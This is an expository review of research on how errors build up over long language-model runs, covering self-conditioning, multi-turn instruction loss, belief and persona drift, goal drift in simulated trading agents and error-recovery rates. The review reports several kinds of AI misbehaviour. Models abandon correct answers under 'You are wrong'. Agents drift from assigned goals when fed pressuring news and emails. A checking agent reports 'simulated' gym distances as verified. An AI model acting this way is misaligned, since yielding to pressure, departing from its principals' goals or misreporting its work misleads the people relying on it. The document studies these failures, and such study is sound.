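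The experiment with rewritten histories could settle this. A model whose history is half wrong will tend to improve if it makes errors in fewer than half of the next turns, and will get worse if it makes errors in more than half. Sinha and colleagues show that accuracy falls as the injected error rate rises, but they do not estimate k or look for the error rate at which the process would settle. Their result establishes that k is above zero for models that answer without reasoning, but not that it is above 1, which a collapse would require under this simple rule.

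### Why models that reason first resisted the effect

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of wrong replies in the history, even when all of them were wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that reinforcement learning rewards correct results, which may weaken the model's habit of continuing the text in the most likely way. The other is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn fresh. In the reasoning the researchers read, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

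Which explanation is right matters because a change in the model's habits could protect it in other tasks too, whereas ignoring earlier answers helps only if the model can do without them. In the addition task it can, because the user's words are still in the context and it could in principle work out the total again from them. A coding agent that has edited twenty files has no clean record to go back to, because the files it has to work with contain its own mistakes.

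The Gemma3 models still conditioned on their errors when told to think step by step. But the researchers had to leave the reasoning from earlier turns in the history, because without it the models copied the pattern in their context and stopped reasoning, despite the instruction. The Gemma3 test therefore differed from the Qwen3 test in both the models' training and the history, so comparing the two tests does not show which difference explains the results.

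Removing old turns also helped. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could read only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it could read, the better it did. Removing turns shortens the context as well as removing errors, so either could explain the gain. It also works only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Where older turns still matter, developers have to use something like compaction, which can lose information from them.

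Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. The largest number of words that a model could add up in one answer with at least 80 per cent accuracy was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six. These figures are from 2025 and come from a task in which the user supplies every step.

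### Errors within a chain of reasoning

Deleting the reasoning after each turn doesn't help with a mistake made earlier in the same chain of reasoning. Guo and colleagues studied this case using puzzles that require a sequence of moves from one arrangement of items to another. They call the number of moves at which accuracy falls to 50 per cent the deterministic horizon, and it ranged from 19 to 31 across the twelve models they tested. The horizon was 19 or 20 moves for the open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 28 for those with about 70 billion, and 22 for GPT-4o. It was highest, at 31, for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length.

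They also compared the arrangements that a model claimed to have reached with those its moves would actually produce. They divided the number of arrangements that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. This ratio fell from 0.83 at depth 5 to 0.45 at depth 20 and 0.04 at depth 50, where the model was reasoning almost entirely about arrangements that its moves had not produced.

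This drift could come from one bad step that spoils the rest or from many separate errors. Guo and colleagues report that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely, which is what feedback would produce. But errors would also cluster if some puzzles, or some stretches of a puzzle, were harder than others. To distinguish feedback from differences in difficulty, researchers would have to insert the errors themselves, as in the experiment with rewritten histories.

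The gap between about 30 moves here and 2,176 additions for GPT-5 is less surprising given that both the models and the tasks differ. In the addition task, the user says what to do at each step, while in the puzzles the model has to find the moves and keep track of the arrangement. When the models could call a program that solves such puzzles, they got 76 to 94 per cent right at depths above 20, compared with 17 to 42 per cent unaided. The program both finds the moves and tracks the arrangement, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two the models had failed at.

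Guo and colleagues go further and argue that extended reasoning itself causes the failure. On their account, the model's attention spreads over more and more text as the chain grows, so its hold on the current arrangement weakens. They see this as a limit of the architecture that training cannot remove. They tried three cheaper remedies than a solver:

| Remedy | Gain in accuracy at depths above 20 |
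|---|---|
| Telling the model how many moves the solution needs | 3.6 to 6.9 points |
| Encouraging the model to reason at greater length | 0.6 to 1.2 points |
| Training on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest length | 0.9 points |

These small gains don't prove an architectural limit. The training test used one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Encouraging longer reasoning raised accuracy slightly, whereas it should have lowered accuracy if long reasoning caused the failures, at least if the models did reason for longer. The direct evidence on attention is a correlation of about −0.7 between its spread and accuracy in five models. Both change with depth, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The researchers calculate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11 per cent of the growth in error that their formula requires. They attribute the rest to weakening attention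 to key tokens, which they did not measure separately.

### Errors that persist without multiplying

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) followed an error through a run more directly. He gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code, add two numbers and copy a random token. If the code had come up before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in its history, and Serval scored each part of the task separately.

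In 20 runs the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying the code and adding stayed near 0.4 per cent per step. But the hazard rate for duplicates rose from 0.19 per cent per step in the first half of the run to 1.1 per cent in the second.

Much of that rise, which looks like self-conditioning, has another explanation. Repeats of a code from 150 or 300 records earlier can occur only late in a run, and the model missed many of them. For codes from 5 or 40 records earlier, it did no worse in the second half than in the first. False alarms, in which it reported a new code as a duplicate, rose from 1 in the first half to 39 in the second, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse with new ones. When Serval then counted only steps before which the model had made no error of any kind, the hazard rate still rose, although this result rests on five late errors on each of the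 two machines he used. At least part of the increase apparently does not depend on earlier mistakes.

In a further experiment, shortly after step 100, Serval replaced the counter in the model's latest answer with a number that was 10 too high, changed nothing else and let the run continue to step 200. Sixteen to twenty steps after the change, the counter was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. In another 20 runs with the same alteration, he put a reminder of the last valid count before each new message, and all 20 returned to the true count within two steps.

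The error persisted but did not grow, because the model added 1 correctly at each step and the gap stayed at 10. The addition task's scoring rule would count the altered number as one error and every later step as correct. In the feedback equation, the error remains after each round (s = 1) but causes no new ones (r = 0), so the gain is 1. With the reminder, s drops to zero within two steps.

The model had little information to use besides the last number. The instructions asked for a running count, and the natural way to continue one is to add 1. The model could have noticed the alteration only by comparing the two latest numbers in its history or recounting the messages. The reminder worked because the experimenter knew the true value, which a real agent's software may not know. The counter is also about as simple as a stored value can be, and the result comes from one small model.

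Serval also found that irrelevant text can trigger such an error. When he placed a block of prose and made-up codes before each record, the counter went wrong at some point in all 20 runs, while copying and addition were hardly affected. The prompt was only 14 per cent longer at step 100, so total length is an unlikely explanation. He suspects that the block may interrupt the pattern of the history, but his experiments do not identify the mechanism.

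In a shorter version of this test, with 200 records, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when an exact reminder came before each message, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder right after the first counter error was much less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one, 5 never returned to the true count, 4 recovered and stayed correct to the end, and 4 recovered but later went wrong again. All of these runs continued to receive irrelevant text, so the relapses may have been new errors.

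### A false goal in a long game

A wrong goal can be harder to expose than a wrong counter, which is easy to fix once someone supplies the right number. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) retells a case from Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, in which the model played a Pokémon game. At one point a guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink. Lemonade works in the original 1996 game, but the guard wants tea in the 2004 remake. Gemini 2.5 Pro came to believe several times that it needed the tea, and spent "many, many hours" trying to find it or give it to the guard.

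The idea probably came from training data about the remake. Once it was in the context, the model reread it at every step as part of its instructions to itself. Breunig's *Managing Your Context Is the Key to Successful Agents* quotes Google's report, which calls this "context poisoning" and says that false information in the agent's goals or summary could take a very long time to undo. Searching did little to correct the mistake, because not finding the tea in one building was only weak evidence that the game contained none, and there was always another building to try.

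One false belief led to many useless actions here, but the case does not show that it led to further false beliefs. As with the counter, the damage grew the longer the error remained. Google's researchers also noticed, in what they call an anecdotal observation, that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Without a comparison run of the same length and a clean history, nobody can tell whether the context's length or its contents caused the repetition.

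### How common is this in agent failures?

Sinha and colleagues tried to estimate how often something like self-conditioning occurs outside their addition task. They read a published set of failed agent runs with annotators' descriptions of what went wrong. They looked for runs in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake, or its own earlier output had led it to misjudge its progress or the cause of a failure. By their count, such runs made up roughly 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, 33 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, where the agent does household chores in a text-based world.

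These are shares of failed runs, so they don't measure how often agents fail or how often they make a mistake and still succeed. Sinha and colleagues warn that whether a step in such a task is correct is a matter of judgment. In one of their examples, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Its earlier failed searches may have caused this pattern, or it may not have known a better way to search, in which case it would have done the same with an empty history. The annotations cannot distinguish these explanations. Rerunning the agent from the same point, with the failed searches removed from the context and the shop unchanged, could distinguish them.

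## How long conversations change a model's answers

In a conversation, the user writes part of the context. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list of customers. The user wants them sorted by date of last purchase but doesn't say so, and the model guesses and sorts them by name. The user may notice and correct the guess, a check that a model working alone doesn't have. But the user may also miss it and ask for a button that shows the first ten customers. The model then builds the button on the wrong order, and the user's request seems to confirm that the order was right.

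### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user reveals a task gradually. They split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the gradual version, the first message only asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. A model that has been given Jay's hourly rate and his target, but not the melting rate, may answer three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt every hour.

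GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn, choosing it based on the tested model's last reply. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or no pieces were left. The tested model could therefore make several attempts, but it had only one when the whole instruction came in a single message.

All 15 models still did worse when given the instructions gradually. Scores fell by an average of 39 per cent across models and tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote correct database queries 93 per cent of the time from full instructions but 46 per cent when the instructions came gradually. When the researchers sent all the pieces together as a list, models kept 95 per cent of their original score, so splitting the instructions lost little information. Two models that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the rest, although reasoning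 had protected the Qwen3 models from self-conditioning in the addition task.

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times to measure ability and consistency separately. They call a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction its aptitude, and the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles its unreliability. In gradual conversations, aptitude fell by 16 per cent and unreliability rose by 112 per cent. Good and bad runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

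Most of the loss was therefore in consistency, but this is partly because of how aptitude and unreliability are defined. On a task scored pass or fail, a model that goes from succeeding in ten of ten runs to six of ten keeps an aptitude of 100, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The result shows that models could usually still solve the task in some runs.

The researchers trace the failures to several behaviors. Models give complete answers too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. When new information arrives, they rely on those answers and patch them instead of starting again, so early errors propagate into later answers. They also write long replies, which contain more assumptions, and give too little weight to the middle turns of the conversation.

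The loss doesn't seem to grow with the number of turns. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. The loss already appeared with two pieces, and splitting them further made little difference. If errors multiplied from turn to turn, performance should have been much worse with eight pieces than with two.

### Restating the instructions

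The same researchers tried two ways of reminding the model what the user had said. These are average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the user gives the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original text in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
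| One piece per turn, then all pieces restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating everything in a final message recovered about half of the loss. That message contains the same information as the single message in the second row, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower when it came after a conversation. The earlier conversation still lowered scores after the models had all the information, whether because of their own early guesses or simply the extra text. The table suggests that a user would do better to copy the full instructions into a new conversation than to repeat them in the old one.

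### Do newer models still get lost?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, reran the test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gradual version lowered scores by 14 points for Luna, 16 for Grok, 19 for GPT-4o, 21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 for Qwen3-14B. The newer commercial models lost less than GPT-4o, but their losses were still substantial. These results can't safely be compared with those of Laban and colleagues, who used different settings and found a 28-point drop for GPT-4o.

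Li and colleagues also tested whether the model's own earlier replies lowered its scores. They replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its last answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. On a subset of conversations, they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply, and the gain was practically the same. The effect therefore came from the replies' content, not their length.

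Removing the model's earlier replies raised scores by 2.7 points overall, about a seventh of the average loss, but the effect varied by task. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that call software tools. They fell by 13 points on programming tasks, presumably because deleting the earlier replies removed useful code along with bad guesses.

In 237 conversations that had gone badly, the researchers replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement raised the final score in 64 per cent of the conversations. Some would have helped by luck, since the researchers tried about six per conversation. When they repeated 60 of the strongest replacements twice, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time. How early the replaced reply came made little difference. If early errors had grown as the conversation went on, replacing early replies should have helped much more than replacing late ones.

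In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation for the loss. They argue that the models do not lack ability and that the loss comes from a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. In their experiments, a method that mediates between the two reduced the loss. This explanation fits the early guesses well but the last row of the table less well, since by then the user had stated everything and the models still fell short.

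Training can remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's score on instructions given gradually rose from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent after researchers trained it to hold back its answer while information was missing. Answering too early evidently causes much of the loss, at least in that small model.

Scores also level off early in *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark in which users make an opening request and two follow-ups. Every model's score fell most at the first follow-up and then stayed roughly flat. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 74.7 per cent on the opening request, about 65 on the first follow-up and 68.6 on the second. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the model that judged the answers wasn't given tool results from earlier requests and so couldn't always trace reused information to its source. Two follow-ups are also too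 few to show what happens in a long conversation.

### Asking a model to think again

In these experiments, each turn adds information. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) tested follow-up turns that add none in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*. They asked a multiple-choice question, then replied nine times with "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong", whether or not the answer was right.

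Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 40.7 per cent of five-option maths questions correctly on the first turn, but as few as 30.1 per cent on later turns when told "Think again". This drop of about a quarter overstates any lasting decline, because it compares the first turn with the worst later one and accuracy went up and down between turns. When told "You are wrong", GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 31.5 to 19.1 per cent, about the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Both models had to reply with a single letter and could not reason first.

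When He and colleagues repeated 500 of the questions nine times without any challenge, Gemini's accuracy changed by less than 3 points, so the decline came from the challenge rather than the number of turns. Models may yield to challenges partly because training on users' approval rewards agreement.

To describe how accuracy changes, the researchers used a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Here the states are "right" and "wrong", and the probabilities are the two rates from *Correction and Corruption*, γ for spoiling a right answer and c for correcting a wrong one. If a is the share of right answers, then

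a(next) = (1 − γ)·a + c·(1 − a)

Suppose a model starts with 80 right answers out of 100, with γ = 0.1 and c = 0.2. At the first "Think again", it spoils 8 of the 80 and repairs 4 of the 20, which leaves 76. The next turns bring 73.2 and 71.2. The decline slows because there are fewer right answers to spoil and more wrong ones to repair. It stops where the two flows are equal, at

c/(c + γ) = 0.2/0.3 = 66.7 per cent

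A model that starts with 40 right answers rises toward the same level, through 48 and 53.6. Once it reaches that level, individual answers keep changing, but the number of right answers does not. Accuracy falls to zero only if c is zero, meaning that the model never corrects a wrong answer. Even pure guessing prevents this, since a model that switched to a random other option at every turn would settle at 20 per cent on questions with five options.

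He and colleagues estimated the two rates from most of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. For "Think again", the prediction at the tenth turn was off by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini. Averaged across the three challenges, Gemini's estimated long-run accuracy was 12 points below its starting level. On very hard questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose by about 2 points from a starting level of about 10 per cent. The researchers suspect that the model was switching at random away from wrong guesses, a pattern the chain would produce.

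The chain can't rule out a collapse by itself, because any chain with fixed rates above zero settles at some level. The evidence against a collapse is that fixed rates describe ten turns fairly well. Estimates beyond ten turns are extrapolations. For "Are you sure?", the chain's estimate of Gemini's long-run accuracy is 25.8 per cent, which is below the lowest observed value of 36.4 per cent.

Repeating the question in new words with each challenge reduced Gemini's average long-run loss of accuracy from 12 to 4 points. But Claude 3.5 Haiku still fell from 80.4 to 50.0 per cent when the reworded question came with "You are wrong", while GPT-4o lost at most 5.4 points on an easier test. These models are all old, and current ones may not show the same decline.

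The researchers also asked survey questions that have no right answer, and counted any change from the first reply as a loss. Gemini's long-run figure also fell on these questions, by 5 to 15 points, but this drop measures changed answers rather than errors.

### Debate, reading and changed opinions

The same caution applies to *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), in which Geng, Chen and colleagues asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the question again. In some runs, the model spent ten rounds in a debate or with another model trying to persuade it, and the topics were moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. In others, it read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, or researched them on the web, and the questions were about politics.

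They measured stated belief by having the model choose between two positions. To measure behaviour, they gave it a task in which each available action implied a position, such as booking a restaurant for someone with views on eating meat. The percentages below are the share of cases in which the position changed.

| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behaviour |
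|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |

Persuasion changed GPT-5's stated beliefs even more, and the shift reached 72.7 per cent when the other model relied on facts. Web research changed stated beliefs by at most 11 per cent, less than reading did.

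Every model's behaviour changed, but these changes didn't closely match changes in its stated beliefs. GPT-5 changed its stated beliefs more often than its behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse in debates. Totals like these don't show whether a model changed both on the same questions.

The experiments don't establish that these changes are errors. A model given a good argument about a moral dilemma should sometimes change its answer. The researchers also chose risky requests on which the two models initially disagreed, so the models could agree only if at least one changed its answer. The reading results are more worrying because the model's stated views shifted toward the politics of the text even though nobody was trying to persuade it. For Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, blacking out the sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently reduce the shift. Geng and colleagues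 conclude that the general slant of the material matters more than particular facts, though this check covered only ten questions.

The shifts grow with the length of the exchange on some measures but not others. Under persuasion, stated beliefs moved in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing up to the tenth round. Longer reading of conservative texts produced larger shifts, but with progressive texts the shift came early or not at all, perhaps because most models already leaned progressive and had less room to move. These experiments can't test the effect of restating instructions, because the model's first answer was its own and no user had asked it to maintain that answer.

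### Drift from an assigned character

Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from the character its developers assigned it, usually that of a helpful assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites 2024 work by a different Li and colleagues, who let LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself and found significant drift within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), they suggested that the model's attention to its opening instructions declines as the conversation grows.

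How much a model changes depends heavily on the subject of the conversation, not only on its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used GPT-5 to play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with Qwen 3 32B, and tracked a direction in Qwen's internal activity that separates its usual assistant character from others. Qwen moved only slightly away from the assistant character in conversations about coding and writing. It moved much further when the user talked through emotional problems or discussed whether AI systems are self-aware.

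Even coding sessions can cause drift if they are long enough. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 models and uses recorded sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long. Some models changed their tone and how they described themselves almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Compaction did not reliably undo the drift, but a single message restating the intended character largely did. The comparison across models used a transcript they had not written, so it doesn't show how far each would drift on its own output. A change of tone also doesn't show that the code got worse.

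### Drift from an assigned goal

Departing from a goal is closer to an error, because the user has told the agent what to do. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a simulated stock portfolio to manage and a goal such as maximising profit. Over 30 trading quarters, the agents received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal, in this case cutting emissions, but no instruction to switch. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1, based on how much less of its budget an agent put into stocks that fit its goal than it did without this pressure.

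When the prompt simply named profit as the goal, the four agents scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that profit was their only goal and that they should ignore emissions. With this prompt, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. In another test, agents had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to their main one. They drifted more the longer the temporary phase lasted. Arike and colleagues link this to a growing tendency to continue the pattern in the context, much as in self-conditioning.

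Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, showed practically no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over a portfolio, along with its full history, from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted.

Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking generally made the inherited drift worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered from the same inherited error. The misleading emails and news continued throughout these steps, so where the drift grew, the history alone was not the cause.

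All the models had the original goal in their system prompt the whole time. Clearer wording helped in some cases. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt specified that the budget included stocks the agent already held. Most other models improved little or not at all.

In a final test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to demand lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking in most runs. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit. Their earlier actions had been correct under the original goal and became a bad example only when the goal changed.

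## How often agents notice and undo their own errors

To recover from an error, an agent has to detect that something is wrong, find the step or belief that caused it, and repair whatever the error has changed since. If any of these steps fails, the error survives. An agent can identify the right goal without fully returning to it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the inherited portfolio. In the feedback equation, recovery lowers s, the share of errors that survive a round, so it strongly affects whether errors level off or grow.

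### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed bugs in software projects, carried out tasks in a terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and language models judged whether the agent later acknowledged it. In 38.5 per cent of the runs with a mistake, the agent never acknowledged it. Agents that noticed a mistake had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

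The evidence against an error is often already in the context. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and 72 per cent contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure. In 88 per cent of those, no agent acted on it. One checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents that did respond typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same loop returned in another form. No response completely removed the error, but this is likely in a sample of failed runs, since runs in which agents fully repaired their errors would mostly have succeeded.

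Locating a mistake is difficult even for a model that reads the whole run afterwards. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to find the first mistake in each run. The best scores were 26.8 per cent on software runs and 32.3 per cent on terminal runs. The test is strict, because naming a neighbouring step counts as wrong, and the human annotators didn't always agree either. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the annotations did better. Using it to choose among several runs of the same task raised success on one terminal benchmark from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent. This gain came from selecting better runs, not from agents repairing their errors.

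A failing test or an error message helps because it adds information. A model that misread a specification when writing a function may misread it again when checking the function, but the result of running the code doesn't depend on how the model read the specification. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, one of the field's important negative results is that asking a model to correct its own reasoning does not reliably improve that reasoning without outside evidence.

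An outside signal can also help a model avoid revising correct answers. The model in the "Think again" example, which corrected 20 per cent of its wrong answers each round and spoiled 10 per cent of its right ones, ended up with a third of its answers wrong. If the same model revises only when a test fails, and the test fails for 90 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones, it corrects 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of the wrong answers per round and spoils 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 of the right ones. The share of wrong answers then settles at 0.005/0.185, or 2.7 per cent, although the model is no better at revising. In practice the share would be higher, because a test that misses an error once will usually miss it again.

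In the software runs studied by Rahman and colleagues, the agents' own reasoning missed 76 per cent of first mistakes, yet the agents solved 72 per cent of the tasks. In the terminal runs, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 per cent of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to outside feedback, since failing tests in the software runs exposed errors and passing tests confirmed the fixes. Feedback may not be the whole explanation, because terminals print error messages too. Recovery here also means solving the task, so a harder set of tasks would lower the recovery rate whatever the feedback.

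### Measured recovery rates

*When to Intervene?* follows individual errors instead of whole runs. It covers 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs, with annotations proposed by two language models and checked by three researchers. An error counts as recovered once its effect on the task is gone. In one run, an agent looking for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem one step later and had the airline's site open again three steps after that.

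On OSWorld, a set of tasks in desktop and browser applications, agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors, or 54.8 per cent. On a set of web tasks, agents recovered from 66 of 201, or 32.8 per cent. The median recovery took two steps on OSWorld and three on the web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48. Agents that recognised an error usually did so within about a step, but the time they then needed to repair it varied much more. The two sets of results are hard to compare because different models did the tasks and the web recordings contain no screenshots.

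These figures don't fit the three-state model's assumption that every error has the same chance of recovery at each step. If half of all errors disappeared within two steps and the rest kept the same chance, only about 3 per cent would be left after ten steps, but on OSWorld 45 per cent were never repaired. Some of those runs may have ended before the agent could make a repair, but it seems more likely that agents fix some errors almost at once and others hardly ever. The second kind determines how many errors accumulate in a long run.

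Newer models can do considerably better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6 per cent of its OSWorld errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9 per cent. On tasks where both models and Kimi K2.5 made errors, the two Claude rates were 43.8 and 64.4 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 also made fewer errors. It left 117 unrepaired in 339 runs, about one every three runs, while 3.7 Sonnet left 320 in 304 runs, about one per run.

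Recovering from only some errors apparently did not make agents more likely to complete a task. They completed 60.0 per cent of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0 per cent of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6 per cent of those in which they recovered from none. Task difficulty would explain part of this difference, since both recovery and success are more likely on easier tasks.

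After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type and 47.5 per cent of later errors of a different type. The researchers suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. But error types that an agent has already repaired are more likely to be easy to repair, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent learned anything.

Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did far worse. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra judge its steps on two tool-use benchmarks, BFCL-v3 and τ²-bench. On BFCL-v3, 79.4 per cent of runs contained an error and 16.3 per cent of all steps were wrong. On τ²-bench, the figures were 96.0 and 28.7 per cent. The model later corrected fewer than one in five of its wrong steps on each benchmark. It corrected all its errors in 18.0 per cent of the runs with errors on BFCL-v3 and 3.4 per cent of those on τ²-bench.

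| Source | Agent | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When to Intervene?*, OSWorld | three large models | the error's effect is gone | 54.8% of errors |
| *When to Intervene?*, web tasks | GPT-5 | the error's effect is gone | 32.8% of errors |
| Li and Cai, BFCL-v3 | Qwen3-8B | a later step corrects the wrong one | 19.2% of wrong steps |
| Li and Cai, τ²-bench | Qwen3-8B | a later step corrects the wrong one | 17.5% of wrong steps |
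| Rahman and colleagues | many models | the agent solves the task | 30.5% of runs with a mistake |

The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. If an agent tries the same broken command five times before fixing it, *When to Intervene?* records one recovered error, while a count of wrong steps includes all five. Requiring the agent to solve the task is stricter still, since it can undo its first mistake and then fail because of the next.

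People also fail to recover from some of their errors. *TEC* (2026) compares people and models over repeated attempts at a problem. After an error, people had a recovery rate of 74.5 per cent, compared with 50.0 per cent for the best model tested, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The two did about equally well on first attempts. After a failure, people moved their search queries further and further from the original question, while the models mostly changed the wording. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so this comparison is weak evidence about current models.

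### Does one failure cause the next?

In its developers' tests, SWE-agent, a coding agent released in 2024, eventually succeeded in 90.5 per cent of its attempts to edit a file, but in only 57.2 per cent after one failed edit. This difference does not by itself show that the first failure made the next more likely.

The 90.5 per cent includes edits that worked at once, so the 57.2 per cent for edits that had already failed once was bound to be lower. If both figures describe the same edits, about 78 per cent succeeded on the first try, since 0.778 + 0.222 × 0.572 = 0.905. That is still higher than the 57 per cent that succeeded after a failure, even with further tries allowed. The failed edit may have confused the model, but some edits are also harder than others, and whatever made the first try fail, such as a long file with irregular indentation, is still there for the second.

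Rahman and colleagues report a stronger pattern of the same kind and conclude that one error makes the next far more likely. In software runs, 3.0 per cent of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4 per cent of those that followed a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent.

Differences in difficulty between steps could alone produce a jump of this size. Suppose that 5 per cent of all steps belong to hard stretches where half the steps go wrong regardless of whether earlier steps were correct, and that 1 per cent of the other steps go wrong. A step will then be wrong 37 per cent of the time after a wrong step and 2.3 per cent of the time after a correct one, even though no error causes another.

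Even if the whole pattern were causal, the share of wrong steps wouldn't keep rising. If each step depended only on the one before, the share would level off at these rates to about 5 per cent in the software runs and 11 per cent in the terminal runs. But a correct step doesn't mean that the agent has repaired the earlier error. In 84.1 per cent of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

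*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) examines how much of a failure predictor's score task difficulty can explain, using collections of runs in which the same agent attempted the same task several times. A predictor's score is how often it rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the paper's example, an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that knows only the two tasks' failure rates scores 0.90 across the 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.5, because it rates all ten attempts the same.

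Across 80,036 SWE-agent runs, such a predictor scored 0.945. Predictors based on the beginning of a run were much worse at distinguishing between attempts by the same model at the same task, scoring 0.54 after five turns and 0.65 after twenty. In a second collection of 67,074 runs, they were no better than guessing at any point up to turn 20.

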